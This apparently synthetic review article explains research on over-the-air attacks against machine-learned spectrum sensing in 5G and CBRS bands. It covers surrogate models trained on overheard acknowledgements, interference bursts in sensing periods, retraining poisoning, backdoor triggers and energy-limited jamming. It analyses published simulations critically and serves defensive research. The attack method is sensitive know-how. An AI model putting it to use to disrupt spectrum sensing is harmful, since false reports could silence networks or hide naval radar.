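# Attacks on machine-learned 5G spectrum sharing through the open radio channel

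## How learned spectrum sharing works and what an open channel exposes

Spectrum sharing lets different radio systems use the same frequency band under rules about which gives way. For most of the history of radio, regulators instead gave each band to one kind of user, such as a navy for its radars, broadcasters for television or mobile operators for phones. Little useful spectrum remains to assign, yet many assigned bands go unused in most places for much of the time. The shortage continues in the planning of 6G, the next generation of mobile networks. *6G spectrum sharing gains importance as testing complexity rises* (Tomás, 2026) reports that Martha Suarez, head of the Dynamic Spectrum Alliance, which campaigns for sharing, describes exclusive bands as increasingly hard to find.

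Regulators have begun to admit new users to occupied bands, provided they do not interfere with the incumbent, the user with first right to the band. A new user therefore needs a way to tell when the channel is free. One way is spectrum sensing, which means measuring the received signal to decide whether a channel is in use. Researchers increasingly use machine-learned classifiers to make that decision, and some have studied how a nearby attacker with a radio could disrupt them. In simulation, such an attacker can do considerable harm to the classifier. The attacker can receive whatever the new user transmits, and can transmit into the same channel that the new user is measuring.

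### One time slot

*Adversarial Deep Learning for Over-the-Air Spectrum Poisoning Attacks* (Sagduyu, Shi and Erpek, 2019) models a single channel shared by a transmitter, its receiver, an adversary, and a background traffic source that acts as the incumbent. It divides time into slots of equal length.

Each slot begins with a short sensing period, in which the transmitter stays quiet and measures the power it receives. This reading consists of noise, plus whatever part of the incumbent's power reaches the transmitter if the incumbent is sending. The transmitter feeds its ten most recent readings, including this one, to its classifier, which returns "idle" or "busy". The earlier readings help because the incumbent in this model, once it starts sending, continues until its packet queue is empty, so one busy slot makes another more likely. The transmitter sends data for most of the slot if the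 classifier returns "idle" and waits for the next slot if it returns "busy". The slot ends with a short feedback period, in which the receiver sends a brief acknowledgement (ACK) if the data arrived.

Whether the data arrives depends on the signal-to-interference-plus-noise ratio (SINR), which is the power of the wanted signal at the receiver divided by the sum of the noise and every other signal there. The 2019 model counts a transmission as successful if this ratio is at least 3. If the noise power is set to 1 and channel conditions are average, the positions and powers in the simulation give the wanted signal a power of 10 at the receiver. While the incumbent is silent, the ratio is 10/1 and the data gets through. When the incumbent transmits, it adds a power of 5 at the receiver, so the ratio drops to 10/(1 + 5), or about 1.7, and the data is lost.

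The classifier can make two kinds of error. A false alarm is an idle channel judged busy, and the false-alarm rate is the fraction of idle slots misjudged this way. A misdetection is a busy channel judged idle, and the misdetection rate is the fraction of busy slots misjudged this way. A false alarm makes the newcomer miss a slot it could have used, but doesn't affect the incumbent. A misdetection leads the newcomer to transmit at the same time as the incumbent, which may disrupt both transmissions, including the one the sharing rules are meant to protect.

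Sagduyu and colleagues tuned their classifier to keep the larger of the two error rates as small as possible. Accuracy would have been a poor measure because their test data held 403 busy slots and only 97 idle ones. A classifier that always answered "busy" would have been right about four times out of five, but the transmitter would never have sent anything. Their tuning treats the two errors as equally bad, which a regulator with a radar to protect would not do.

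### The 3.5 GHz band

Sharing of this kind already happens on a large scale in the Citizens Broadband Radio Service (CBRS), the US scheme for the band from 3550 to 3700 MHz. The federal rules, in eCFR's *Citizens Broadband Radio Service* (2015), rank users in three tiers. Incumbents have the highest priority, and they are mainly federal radars, many of them on navy ships. Holders of Priority Access Licenses come next. Each license covers a 10 MHz channel in one county, and a county can have at most seven. Everyone else has General Authorized Access and may use whatever spectrum the higher tiers leave free. A commercial base station (a gNodeB in 5G terms) may transmit only on frequencies granted by a Spectrum Access System (SAS), an automated coordinator that a private company runs under federal authorisation. A network of sensors called the Environmental Sensing Capability (ESC), usually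 near the coast, detects federal radar signals and reports them to the SAS, which must then suspend the affected base stations or move them to another channel.

Google will stop running its SAS in June 2027, according to *CBRS Users Should Plan Early for a Spectrum Manager Switch, Federated Says* (Neenan, 2026). *Citizens Broadband Radio Users Depend on Free Tier, New America Says* (Neenan, 2026) reports that supporters of the CBRS band also fear disruption from higher power limits or an auction.

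Sagduyu, Erpek and Shi (2021), in *Adversarial Machine Learning for 5G Communications Security*, applied the slot model to this band, moving the classifier from the transmitter to the ESC. The ESC reports "idle" or "busy" to the SAS, the SAS informs the gNodeB, the gNodeB sends its data if the channel is free, and the phone at the other end returns an ACK. The federal rules use the same chain of parties but allow more time. Once the ESC has reported a radar, the SAS has 300 seconds to confirm that a base station has stopped or moved, whereas the model makes a new decision in every slot. A false "busy" that takes one slot from the modelled transmitter could therefore keep a real base station off its channel for as long as the suspension lasts. But an attacker trying to learn from outside how the sensor classifies signals would have far fewer decisions to learn from than in the model.

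### Why use a neural network

A simple energy detector measures power and compares it with a threshold. This takes little computation and may be enough for some bands, but radar in CBRS is harder to detect. *Radar Detection in the CBRS Band* (Baduwal and Paudel, 2026) gives the performance target for an ESC as 99% detection within 60 seconds, for signals as weak as −89 dBm per megahertz, about a trillionth of a watt in each megahertz of bandwidth. At that level, an energy detector cannot distinguish a distant radar from a nearby phone network, because either one raises the measured power.

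A matched filter does better by comparing the incoming signal with a stored template of the radar's waveform, and it can meet the CBRS target when the template fits. But it requires knowing the waveform in advance, and radars vary. The pulses last a few microseconds and typically repeat a few hundred times a second, with gaps when the antenna turns away. One measurement campaign that Baduwal and Paudel cite recorded more than 223,000 pulses around 3570 MHz, and their strengths varied by more than 40 dB, a factor of ten thousand.

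A deep neural network needs no hand-written template because it learns from labelled recordings which patterns go with radar, including patterns an engineer might not have thought to describe. The survey reports over 99% accuracy for one such detector, ESC+, at an SINR of 17 dB, and similar performance for another, DeepRadar, above 20 dB. Those are favourable conditions, with the radar fifty to a hundred times stronger than interference and noise combined. Baduwal and Paudel also warn that most of these systems were trained on data gathered in controlled settings and may not carry over to a live band. Under the federal rules, an ESC must use "approved methodologies", which need not include a neural network. Attacks on a neural ESC therefore target a plausible design, but not necessarily the one deployed on the coast today.

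In the simpler slot model, Sagduyu and colleagues compared their deep network, which had three hidden layers, with a support vector machine, an older method that draws the widest possible margin between two classes. The support vector machine misclassified 16.49% of idle slots as busy and 1.74% of busy slots as idle, compared with 0% and 0.74% for the deep network. Nearly all of the improvement was in false alarms, which waste idle slots that the newcomer could use to transmit. A network with a single hidden layer reached 96.88% accuracy, compared with 99.26% for the deep one. The deep network was also fast enough to be practical, taking 0.31 milliseconds per decision on an Nvidia Jetson Nano, a small embedded computer.

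### The vocabulary of attacks

Research on attacks against learned models developed around images, spam filters and malware detectors, and radio researchers adopted most of its terms. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, divides attacks into those that happen during a model's training and those that happen after its deployment.

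In an *exploratory attack*, the attacker observes a target and trains their own model, called a surrogate, to predict its behavior. An adversary near a transmitter might log the power received at the start of each slot and whether an ACK follows, then train the surrogate to predict the ACK from the power. The nearest term in the NIST taxonomy is model extraction, though extraction usually aims at the model itself, while the radio attacker only needs predictions.

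An *evasion attack* changes a trained model's input so that the model decides wrongly. The change is often a perturbation, a small signal or alteration of data designed to cause the error. For example, an attacker can transmit a short burst of power during the sensing period, in a slot when the incumbent is silent. The classifier then receives a reading that resembles a busy channel and returns "busy".

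*Training-time poisoning*, which some papers call a causative attack, corrupts the data used to train or retrain a model. If the transmitter periodically collects new readings to update its classifier, an adversary can send bursts during that collection so that the classifier keeps making mistakes after the bursts stop. When many devices train a model together, the attacker can corrupt the labels instead. *Self-Adaptive and Robust Federated Spectrum Sensing without Benign Majority for Cellular Networks* (2025) considers compromised devices that label every channel as always busy or always available.

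The 2019 paper, which has "spectrum poisoning" in its title, uses the term more broadly to mean falsifying the transmitter's sensing data over the air at either stage. Most of what it describes under that name is evasion.

Sagduyu and colleagues (2021) also list membership inference, in which the attacker works out whether a classifier learned from a particular transmitter's signals, and Trojan attacks. A Trojan attack plants a trigger in the training data, such as a slight phase shift, and the trained classifier works normally until a signal with that trigger arrives. Many other attacks build on exploratory attacks, because without a surrogate the attacker has to guess which slots are worth disturbing.

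### Four differences from attacking an image classifier

Someone attacking an online image classifier can submit a picture, read the label, alter a few pixels and try again, and the classifier works on exactly the file they sent. Vassilev and colleagues call this query access, and black-box attacks, which are made without inside knowledge of the model, often depend on it. A radio attacker doesn't have this access. Sagduyu and colleagues describe four differences between the two settings in the 2021 paper.

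The attacker's and target's antennas record different readings of the same transmission because signals weaken with distance, bounce off buildings and meet different interference in different places. The attacker has to train the surrogate on their own readings and hope that these carry roughly the same information about the incumbent.

The target also doesn't broadcast its classifier's labels, "idle" and "busy", so the attacker sees only their ambiguous consequences. An ACK means that the classifier returned "idle" and the data arrived. A missing ACK can mean that the transmitter correctly waited, that it waited because of a false alarm, or that it sent data that failed to arrive. The surrogate therefore learns to predict whether there will be an ACK rather than which label the classifier will return. This hinders the attacker less than it might seem, because the only slots worth disrupting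 are those that would have ended in an ACK.

Unlike an image attacker, who can set a pixel to any value, a radio attacker can only add a transmission to whatever is already in the air, and the channel weakens and distorts that transmission on the way. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Secure Communications, Sensing, and Computing Towards Next-Generation Networks* that two early attacks on modulation classifiers, which identify how a signal encodes its bits, ignored the channel and applied the perturbation directly to the received signal. This limits how far their results apply in practice.

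Against a sensor that measures power, an extra transmission can easily make an idle channel look busy but does little to make a busy one look idle. Such an attack therefore typically causes false alarms, which harm the newcomer. A sensor that looks for the shape of radar pulses might be different, since enough added interference could hide the pulses and so harm the radar instead.

Last, the attacker's equipment may record a different kind of data from the target's. One receiver may record raw samples of a signal's amplitude and phase (I/Q data), while another records only a single value for signal strength. Programs that process a photograph all start from pixels, but radios may have no common format, so the surrogate may have to work from features that the target never uses.

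### What the attacker can still observe and change

Sagduyu and colleagues argued in 2019 that an eavesdropper can identify acknowledgements (ACKs) without decoding them, so encrypting their content would not hide them. An ACK is short, comes right after a data transmission and just before the next silent sensing period, and uses a different, more reliable modulation than the data. The gaps between ACKs are whole multiples of the slot length, so the attacker can work out that length and then when sensing ends and data transmission begins. The 2019 model covers one link on one channel. Identifying ACKs would presumably be harder in a crowded cell where many phones send them.

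An attacker can also transmit into the channel that a sensor monitors. CBRS security rules require data links between the ESC and the SAS, and between the SAS and base stations, to be protected from interception and corruption. But the radio signals reaching a sensor's antenna are not a data link, and encryption cannot protect them. If a burst of interference produces a false "radar present" report, the secured links will deliver it to the SAS intact.

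The interference is difficult to detect. *Spectrum Cognition* (2025) describes minimal perturbations as increasingly hard to distinguish from natural signal variation, and notes that robust defences often reduce accuracy or speed. In the 2019 study, bursts in the sensing period cut the simulated transmitter's normalised throughput (successful transmissions divided by idle slots) from 98.96% to 3.13%.

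### Jamming, false reports and imitation incumbents

Attacks on learned sensing overlap with some radio attacks that predate neural networks. Ordinary jamming targets the receiver: the jammer transmits while data is being sent, the SINR falls below the threshold and the data is lost. This takes power throughout a long data period, and the missing ACKs give the victim a strong hint that something is wrong. An attack on the sensing period needs only a short burst, which makes the channel seem to be in use, so the transmitter never sends its data.

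To falsify sensor reports, an attacker must be a member of a network whose sensors pool their findings. An over-the-air attacker works from outside the network, and every sensor still accurately reports what it measured.

The most closely related attack is imitating an incumbent. The attacker transmits a signal with the characteristics of the incumbent's, and other newcomers leave the channel. Selfish attackers do this to use the empty channel themselves, and malicious ones do it only to keep everyone else off. *Defense against Primary User Emulation Attacks in Cognitive Radio Networks* (Chen, Park and Reed, 2008) gave this attack its usual name, primary user emulation. "Primary user" is another term for the incumbent, and a "cognitive radio" is one that senses its surroundings and adapts.

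As an early answer, Chen's dissertation, *Enhancing Attack Resilience in Cognitive Radio Networks*, proposed verifying transmitters by their location and signal characteristics. This suits a fixed television tower much better than a radar on a moving ship. The CBRS rules add another difficulty because they forbid an ESC to store or disclose operational information on the position or movement of any federal system.

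In the 2019 model, the learned attack differs little from emulation at the moment of the burst. The classifier uses only power readings, so it classifies any sufficiently strong signal as the incumbent's, even if the attacker makes no effort to imitate it. The learned attack adds a surrogate, which picks out the slots where a burst will harm the transmitter, and the possibility of corrupting the data used to retrain the classifier.

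## The 2019 spectrum poisoning experiment

The slot model comes from a simulation with four radios at the corners of a square. Sagduyu and colleagues put the transmitter at (0, 0), its receiver at (10, 0), the background source that acts as the incumbent at (0, 10) and the attacker at (10, 10). The transmitter, the background source and the attacker all send at 1,000 times the noise power, and on average a signal weakens with the square of the distance. With the noise power set to 1, the transmitter measures about 1 on an idle channel and about 11 on a busy one. A burst from the attacker, in the opposite corner, adds about 5, half of what the incumbent adds. This raises an idle reading to about 6, which was enough to fool the classifier almost every time.

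Packets reach the incumbent's queue at an average of 0.8 per slot, so about four in five slots are busy. The transmitter trained its network on 500 samples and tested it on 500 more, which gave the 0% false alarm rate and 0.74% misdetection rate reported above. The "idle" and "busy" labels came from the incumbent's true on/off state, which is available in a simulation. A live radio would have to get the labels another way, which matters for the retraining attack described below.

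Sagduyu and colleagues then ran the transmitter for 500 slots with no attacker. It correctly identified all 96 idle slots and transmitted successfully in 95 of them, for a normalised throughput of 95/96, or 98.96%. It also transmitted in two busy slots and failed both times. The success ratio, which is successes divided by attempts, was therefore 95/98, or 96.94%.

### Acknowledgements as labels

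The attacker builds each of its own training samples from its ten latest power readings and a label for whether an ACK followed. The same group had already used this method in a study of ordinary jamming, *Deep Learning for Launching and Mitigating Wireless Jamming Attacks* (Erpek, Sagduyu and Shi, 2018).

The surrogate predicts ACKs instead of channel state because the attacker would waste a burst on an idle slot if the transmitter would have overlooked the slot anyway or a momentary fade would have made the transmission fail. The distinction makes little difference in this simulation. The transmitter succeeded in 95 of its 96 idle slots and in no busy ones, so ACKs almost always matched channel state. They would match less often on a worse link or with a less accurate transmitter.

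The attacker also collected 1,000 samples, using half to train its surrogate and half to test it. In the test half, the surrogate missed 4 of the 95 successful transmissions (4.21%) and wrongly predicted a success in 8 of the 405 slots without one (1.98%).

How long an attacker must listen depends on the length of a slot, which the 2019 simulation does not specify. Erpek and colleagues assumed one power reading per second, so collecting 500 samples would take more than eight minutes. To shorten the wait, they collected only ten and generated 500 more with a generative adversarial network, a pair of models in which one produces synthetic samples and the other is trained to distinguish them from real ones. A surrogate trained on the ten real samples alone missed 21.41% of successes. Adding the synthetic samples reduced this to 10.71%, about the same as with 500 real samples, although the surrogate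 made more false predictions (7.62% against 4.48%). Collecting the ten samples and training the generator took 33 seconds.

### Bursts in the sensing period

In the evasion attack, the attacker takes its own reading at the start of each slot and sends a burst during the rest of the sensing period only if the surrogate predicts an ACK. Under this attack, the transmitter recognised only 3 of 96 idle slots. All three transmissions succeeded, so normalised throughput was 3/96, or 3.13%. The surrogate would be expected to miss about three successes, which suggests that nearly every burst worked. Each burst may also do some harm in later slots, because the false reading stays among the transmitter's ten inputs for the next nine slots.

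A defender looking for jamming during data transmission would find none, and the success ratio would reveal little because three of the transmitter's four attempts succeeded. However, the share of slots in which it transmitted fell from 19.60% to 0.80%. A transmitter that tracked how often its channel appeared idle would detect a sharp drop, though this could be mistaken for the effect of a busier incumbent.

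These figures first appeared in a shorter paper, *Spectrum Data Poisoning with Adversarial Deep Learning* (Shi, Erpek and colleagues, 2019), part of the work the group had presented at a military communications conference in 2018. The layout, the fall from 98.96% to 3.13% and even the individual slot counts are the same, so the longer paper extends the first result rather than replicating it. It adds the comparison with jamming, the attack on retraining and a worked-out defence in which the transmitter deliberately makes some wrong decisions. Both papers rely on runs of 500 slots, of which about 96 are idle, so a single slot changes normalised throughput by about one percentage point. That is too little to undermine the main result, but it matters for some of the smaller differences below.

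### The same energy spent on jamming

An attacker could instead jam the data transmission. To compare the two methods fairly, Sagduyu and colleagues gave both the same energy budget, enough to transmit through the sensing period of every slot. They assumed that sensing takes 10% of a slot and data transmission 90%, ignoring the short feedback period.

Over 500 slots, that budget allows 500 × 0.1 = 50 slots' worth of continuous transmission. Jamming one data period uses 0.9 of a slot, so the jammer can jam 50/0.9, or about 55 data periods, which matches the paper's figure of one ninth of all slots. If all 55 hit transmissions that would have succeeded, 40 of the 95 successes remain, and normalised throughput is 40/96, or 41.67%. Using the same energy to jam sensing periods reduced normalised throughput to 3.13%.

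The size of that gap depends on the assumption that sensing takes up 10% of the slot. Under the same rule, a sensing period of 16% would give the jammer enough energy to hit all 95 successful transmissions, and the evasion attack would lose its advantage. In another respect, the comparison favours the jammer, because the evasion attack doesn't use its whole energy budget. It sends a burst only when the surrogate predicts an ACK, which happened in 99 of the 500 test slots. The energy of 99 bursts would be enough to jam just 11 data periods, and throughput would stay near 87%.

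A jammer with plenty of energy does about as much damage as the bursts. Erpek and colleagues tested one on a channel with much lighter incumbent traffic. When it jammed every slot in which it expected a successful transmission, successes fell from 383 to 25 in 500 slots. When they capped its average power at a fifth of the maximum, 214 transmissions succeeded. Attacking the sensing period saves energy but doesn't cause any kind of harm that jamming can't.

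The surrogate may add nothing to the damage. An attacker who can send a burst in every sensing period doesn't need to predict anything. Bursts in busy slots would be redundant, but bursts in idle slots would still have their effect, so throughput should fall at least as far as it does with the surrogate. Sagduyu and colleagues report no such attacker. The surrogate does cut the number of bursts by about four fifths, which helps an attacker who runs on a battery or wants to stay hidden.

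The 2018 jamming study did include simpler attackers. It measured throughput over all slots, not only the idle ones. Throughput was 0.766 packets per slot without an attack and 0.050 under the learned jammer. It fell to 0.383 when the attacker jammed half the slots at random. A jammer that only compared its current power reading with a well-chosen threshold reduced throughput to 0.140, which was most of the reduction the learned jammer achieved.

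### Poisoning the retraining data

To poison the training data, the attacker must know when the transmitter retrains its classifier. Sagduyu and colleagues assumed that retraining happens at regular intervals and that the attacker can infer the schedule by noting when its surrogate's accuracy shifts. The attacker then sends bursts only during retraining, in slots where it expects an ACK.

Normalised throughput after this training-time poisoning was 87.27%. By that measure it was the mildest of the attacks, but the slot counts are more worrying. Of the 500 slots after retraining, 110 were idle and 390 busy. The transmitter recognised 89 of the idle slots and succeeded in 88. It also classified 69 busy slots as idle and transmitted in all of them, and 8 of those transmissions got through. The total of 96 successes was one more than without any attack, and the percentage was lower mainly because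 this run had more idle slots to divide by.

The attack mainly harms the incumbent. Transmissions into busy slots rose from 2 to 69, and the misdetection rate rose from about 0.5% to nearly 18%. Normalised throughput doesn't reflect this harm because it counts only the newcomer's successes. The success ratio partly reflects it, falling from 96.94% to 60.76%. A burst that makes a trained classifier treat idle slots as busy can therefore make a retrained one treat busy slots as idle, which is the more serious error in a band shared with radar.

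The labels probably explain the reversal. If they still record the incumbent's true state during retraining, each burst creates a sample with a raised power reading and the label "idle", and the network learns to classify a channel with some power on it as idle. A transmitter that labelled new samples with its old classifier would mark the same slots "busy" and would presumably become more cautious. The simulation covers only the first method, which is arguably less realistic because few newcomers would have a reliable record of when the incumbent was transmitting.

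Sagduyu and colleagues also followed the poisoning with each of the other two attacks. The table's success counts for these combined attacks are calculated from the published percentages.

| Attack | Successes / idle slots | Normalised throughput | Success ratio | Slots with a transmission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95 / 96 | 98.96% | 96.94% | 19.60% |
| Evasion (bursts in sensing) | 3 / 96 | 3.13% | 75.00% | 0.80% |
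| Data jamming, same energy budget | 40 / 96 | 41.67% | 40.82% | 19.60% |
| Training-time poisoning | 96 / 110 | 87.27% | 60.76% | 31.60% |
| Poisoning, then evasion | 3 / 110 | 2.72% | 75.00% | 0.80% |
| Poisoning, then data jamming | 41 / 110 | 37.27% | 25.95% | 31.60% |

Adding poisoning to the evasion or jamming attack gained very little. Under evasion, three transmissions succeeded with or without prior poisoning, and the drop in the success rate from 3.13% to 2.72% again reflects the larger number of idle slots. Under jamming, 40 transmissions succeeded without poisoning and 41 with it.

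For poisoning followed by jamming, the paper reports 37.27% in its introduction and results table but 5.45%, with a success ratio of 3.80%, in its description of the attack. The higher figure fits the energy budget, since 96 successes minus 55 jammed slots leaves 41, and 41/110 is 37.27%. The lower figure corresponds to 6 successes, which would require the jammer to hit 90 slots, and may be left over from a calculation without the energy limit.

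### Later work on poisoned training data

In *Attacking Spectrum Sensing With Adversarial Deep Learning*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) combined poisoning with a jamming signal designed to go unnoticed. They attacked a 33-layer network that decides whether a channel contains a signal, as a cognitive radio device in the Internet of Things might. To build the jamming waveform, they split the incumbent's signal into components ordered by strength and kept only the weak ones. The waveform's energy lies mostly at frequencies the signal hardly uses, which receivers tend to monitor less closely. An evolutionary search picked versions that misled the network while changing the signal as little as possible.

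By itself, this waveform was a weaker attack than a perturbation computed with the simplest standard method. Liu and colleagues strengthened it by poisoning the training data with samples in which a signal plus the waveform was labeled "no signal" and the waveform alone was labeled "signal". The network learned to reverse its answer when the waveform was present. The attack is designed to leave the network's performance on clean input intact, which makes it close to the Trojan attack described earlier, with the waveform as the trigger. The waveform can also hide an active incumbent, which is hard to do with bursts of extra power against a trained power-based classifier.

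The experiment tested the attack on a public collection of simulated radio signals. When signals were ten times as strong as the noise, the network was right 92% of the time without an attack. The combined attack lowered its accuracy by nearly 40 percentage points, close to the level of guessing between two answers, while the strongest conventional perturbations lowered it by nearly 30. The combined attack was more effective only above a certain perturbation size. For weak signals, at about a quarter of the noise power, the network was right around 68% of the time without an attack, and conventional perturbations did more damage than the combined attack.

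The attack stayed strong against networks of other designs, while conventional perturbations became much weaker. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the poisoned data, which doesn't depend on the details of one model. But their attacker needs to know the training set and be able to add labelled samples to it. They suggest that one way to add them is through crowdsourced sensing, where many people's devices contribute readings. The 2019 attacker doesn't need this access, because it only transmits while the target is collecting data.

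Later attacks also work over the air. *Transfer-based Adversarial Poisoning Attacks for Online (MIMO-)Deep Receviers* (2024) considers a neural receiver that keeps retraining on pilots, which are known symbols sent with the data. A malicious user disturbs the pilots, which corrupts each update and makes the receiver decode its data poorly. In *Physical Backdoor Attack Against Deep Learning-Based Modulation Classification* (2026), the adversary manipulates symbols before they reach a transmitter's power amplifier, and the amplifier's distortions become the trigger in the training data. *Deep Learning Frameworks for Cognitive Radio Networks* (2024) still lists spectrum data poisoning as an open research challenge.

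### Where the model departs from a real network

The simulated transmitter has only one channel, which Sagduyu and colleagues acknowledge rules out an obvious response to the attack, moving to another frequency. A CBRS base station operates in a 150 MHz band and has a coordinator that can move it to another channel, so an attacker who wanted to silence it might have to falsify readings on several channels at once. The group also tested the classifier with three background sources instead of one, but with no attacker present. The transmitter's errors fell to 0% and 0.26% because the combined signal was stronger and easier to recognise.

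Sagduyu and colleagues also tested the attacks under only one channel model, in which signal strength varies around its average according to a bell curve. They trained the transmitter's classifier under three other models that engineers use for real surroundings, but did not rerun the attacks under them. Misdetections rose to 1.03% with log-normal variation, which imitates obstacles in the path, to 2.04% with Rician fading, where reflections join a direct signal, and to 4.91% with Rayleigh fading, where only reflections arrive. False alarms rose along with them, to 4.42% with Rayleigh fading. Fading would make the attacker's readings less accurate as well as the transmitter's, and would sometimes weaken the attacker's bursts.

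The 2019 experiment keeps the attacker in one place, but an attack's success also depends on distance. Erpek and colleagues tested their jammer at different positions. When it was 24 units from the incumbent instead of 4, its surrogate missed 21.93% of successful transmissions instead of 1.31%. When it was 24 units from the receiver, its predictions were as good as before, but its signal arrived too weak and throughput recovered to 0.558 packets per slot. An attacker who targets sensing would have the same problem with signal strength if it were far from the transmitter, because the transmitter has to detect its burst.

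The attacker must also know when each slot begins. In the simulation it works this out from the gaps between ACKs. A 5G cell broadcasts its synchronisation signals and basic settings, so timing would be easier to obtain there, but acting on it would be much harder. At the 30 kHz subcarrier spacing common in mid-band networks, a 5G slot lasts 0.5 milliseconds, according to *NRSnooper* (Hoang, Pham and colleagues, 2026). A sensing period of one tenth of the slot would last 0.05 milliseconds. The surrogate takes the current slot's reading as one of its inputs, so the attacker has to listen, reach a prediction and transmit before that period ends. On the small computer that Sagduyu and colleagues used, one decision takes around 0.31 milliseconds. The smaller network in the 2018 study needed 0.024 milliseconds, which would still use half the time available. The transmitter would also lose more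 than half the slot while its own classifier decided whether to use it. The attack model makes more sense with sharing decisions that last many milliseconds or longer, or with an attacker who predicts from earlier slots alone, which neither study tried.

Both studies assume that the attacker detects ACKs perfectly, so the surrogate's training labels contain no errors. In 5G, a phone reports both failed and successful reception, and it sends these reports with other information on a separate uplink control channel. Detecting a transmission from the phone would therefore not reveal whether the data arrived.

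Listening in on 5G is difficult but getting easier. Mansour Bahar, Alayón Glazunov and Duvignau (2025), in *How Feasible are Passive Network Attacks on 5G Networks and Beyond?*, reviewed 44 studies and found three main obstacles: base stations aim their signals at particular phones, networks encrypt traffic, and capturing a full channel takes expensive radios. They concluded that the evidence doesn't rule out passive attacks, and noted that no ready-made tool for general 5G monitoring existed. Within a year, Hoang and colleagues had built an open-source receiver that decodes downlink control messages and data in both directions, without breaking the encryption of their contents. On a commercial 100 MHz channel, it kept up in near real time with about 120 active connections per second. In a testbed with single antennas and receivers up to 18 metres away, it recovered 84–98% of the traffic.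 It doesn't cover the uplink control channel, and reception is worst for transmissions from distant phones, which would carry the acknowledgements if the target were a base station.

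## A simulated attack on 5G sharing a band with naval radar

The 2021 CBRS study by Sagduyu and colleagues puts a simulated radar and a 5G signal into the slot model, with the classifier in the ESC. In this simulation the attacker can cut the base station's throughput to zero.

### The radar, the sensor and the attacker

The group simulated the radar in MATLAB, with the sensor 1,000 metres from the radar and the attacker 1,010 metres from it. The radar signal weakens as it would in free space, with no hills or buildings in the way, so the attacker receives it only about 2% more weakly than the sensor does. This layout greatly helps the attacker because it almost removes the difference in reception between the two antennas, which the same paper names as an obstacle to attacking a radio classifier. The paper doesn't give the distance between the attacker and the sensor, or the attacker's power.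 It also places the classifier at the ESC in one passage and at the base station in another.

Each sample for the classifier holds 200 power readings, compared with ten in 2019. The network has two hidden layers of 512 neurons each. Training switches off a random fifth of the neurons at each step so that the network doesn't depend too heavily on a few of them. The group collected 1,000 samples, trained the network on half and tested it on the rest.

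The 5G signal occupies about 9.4 MHz, which would fit in one 10 MHz CBRS channel, but its carrier frequency is 4 GHz, well above the band's 3.7 GHz upper limit. The simulated waveform is also the kind a phone sends, while in the scenario the base station sends the data. Neither mismatch should matter much, because both the classifier and the attacker's surrogate use received power rather than the signal's finer structure.

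### How accurate the two networks were

Without an attacker, the classifier recognised every idle instance and missed 5.6% of the busy ones. The base station would therefore use every opportunity to transmit, but also transmit over the radar in about one of every 18 busy instances.

The attacker collected 1,000 samples of its own, again using half for training, and labelled them by whether an ACK followed. Its surrogate had the same design as the classifier but took 400 inputs instead of 200. The surrogate correctly predicted every ACK, but it also predicted an ACK in 4.8% of the instances that had none. The 2019 surrogate missed about 4% of successful transmissions.

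The paper also reports that 4.48% of the attacker's transmissions were wasted on instances with no ACK, which is probably a misprint for 4.58%. If the 500 test samples split evenly, 12 wrong predictions among the 250 without an ACK give exactly 4.8%. The attacker would then waste 12 of its 262 transmissions, or 4.58%. The energy calculation below is also consistent only with 4.58%.

### Sensing period, pilot signal or control signal

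The paper uses three terms for what the attacker can jam instead of the data alone. The introduction uses the "spectrum sensing" period, the results use the transmitter's "pilot signal", and the conclusion uses "data and control signals". These are different things in 5G. A pilot is a known symbol that a transmitter sends with its data so that the receiver can measure the channel. Control signals carry instructions, such as which phone should transmit next. During the sensing period, the base station sends nothing.

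The paper describes its attack as making an idle channel look busy, so that the base station misses chances to transmit. Only an attack on the sensing period fits this description. Jamming a pilot would be ordinary jamming, because the base station would already have transmitted. The "control signals" in the paper's conclusion are best read as referring to the sensing period too. The simulation doesn't test an attack on 5G's actual control channels.

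### The energy example

Sagduyu and colleagues assume that the data part of a slot lasts nine times as long as the sensing period and that the attacker has enough energy to jam data in 20% of slots. Because 4.58% of this jamming is wasted, the attacker hits a successful transmission in 19.08% of slots (20% × 0.9542), and the paper reports that throughput falls by that amount. The same energy would be enough to disturb every sensing period the attacker wants to target, so throughput falls by 100%.

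The first percentage is probably too low. If only half of all slots would have carried a successful transmission, hitting 19.08% of all slots destroys about 38% of the successes. The published figure is right only if "20% of time slots" means 20% of the slots the base station could have used.

As in the 2019 comparison, the sensing attack doesn't need its whole energy budget. Over 500 slots, the energy to jam 100 data periods is enough for 900 bursts in sensing periods, and the attacker needs only 262. The energy for 262 bursts could instead jam about 29 data periods, which would cut throughput by 11%. The sensing attack does nine times the damage for the same energy because of the assumed nine-to-one ratio between data and sensing periods.

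The 100% figure requires the surrogate to find every instance with an ACK, which the group measured, and every burst to fool the classifier, for which the paper gives no separate count. The 2019 experiment did count transmissions under attack, and 3 of 96 idle slots escaped the attack.

### A jammer that cannot tell the users apart

*Timeliness in NextG Spectrum Sharing under Jamming Attacks with Deep Learning* (Costa and Sagduyu, 2024), which shares an author with the 2021 study, also centres on limited energy. It modelled an incumbent, a newcomer that uses a neural network to sense the channel, and a jammer that uses another network to detect transmissions. The jammer attacks data transmissions but not the sensing period.

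The study measures how out of date the receiver's information becomes, rather than throughput. When a car reports its position, how recent the latest report is matters more than how many reports arrive. The *age of information* is the time since the sender generated the newest update that has arrived. In the model, each slot delivers a fresh update with probability *S*. If the update arrives, the age resets to one slot, and otherwise it grows by one. The probability that the age is *k* slots is then (1 − *S*)^(*k* − 1) × *S*, and the average age is 1/*S* slots. The average is two slots for a newcomer that gets through in half of all slots, and ten for one that gets through in a tenth.

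The jammer's average power is limited, and that average equals its power while jamming multiplied by the share of slots it jams. If it jams a quarter of the slots, it can use four times its average power in each, but if it jams 80% of them, it can use only 1.25 times. It can't distinguish the incumbent from the newcomer and attacks whatever it detects, so it must jam at lower power when the channel is busier. Costa and Sagduyu present this as an advantage of sharing spectrum. The newcomer benefits from the weaker jamming, but the incumbent's traffic also leaves it fewer free slots. The incumbent gets jammed too, which would be a serious problem if it were a radar.

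The 2021 attacker would mostly avoid this drain. Its surrogate predicts the 5G system's ACKs, so the attacker would ignore nearly all slots in which only the radar is active.

Costa and Sagduyu also varied the length of the newcomer's packets from 16 to 128 signal samples. Longer packets are easier for the jammer to detect, so short packets kept the information fresher when the incumbent occupied most slots. Longer packets did better when the channel was mostly free.

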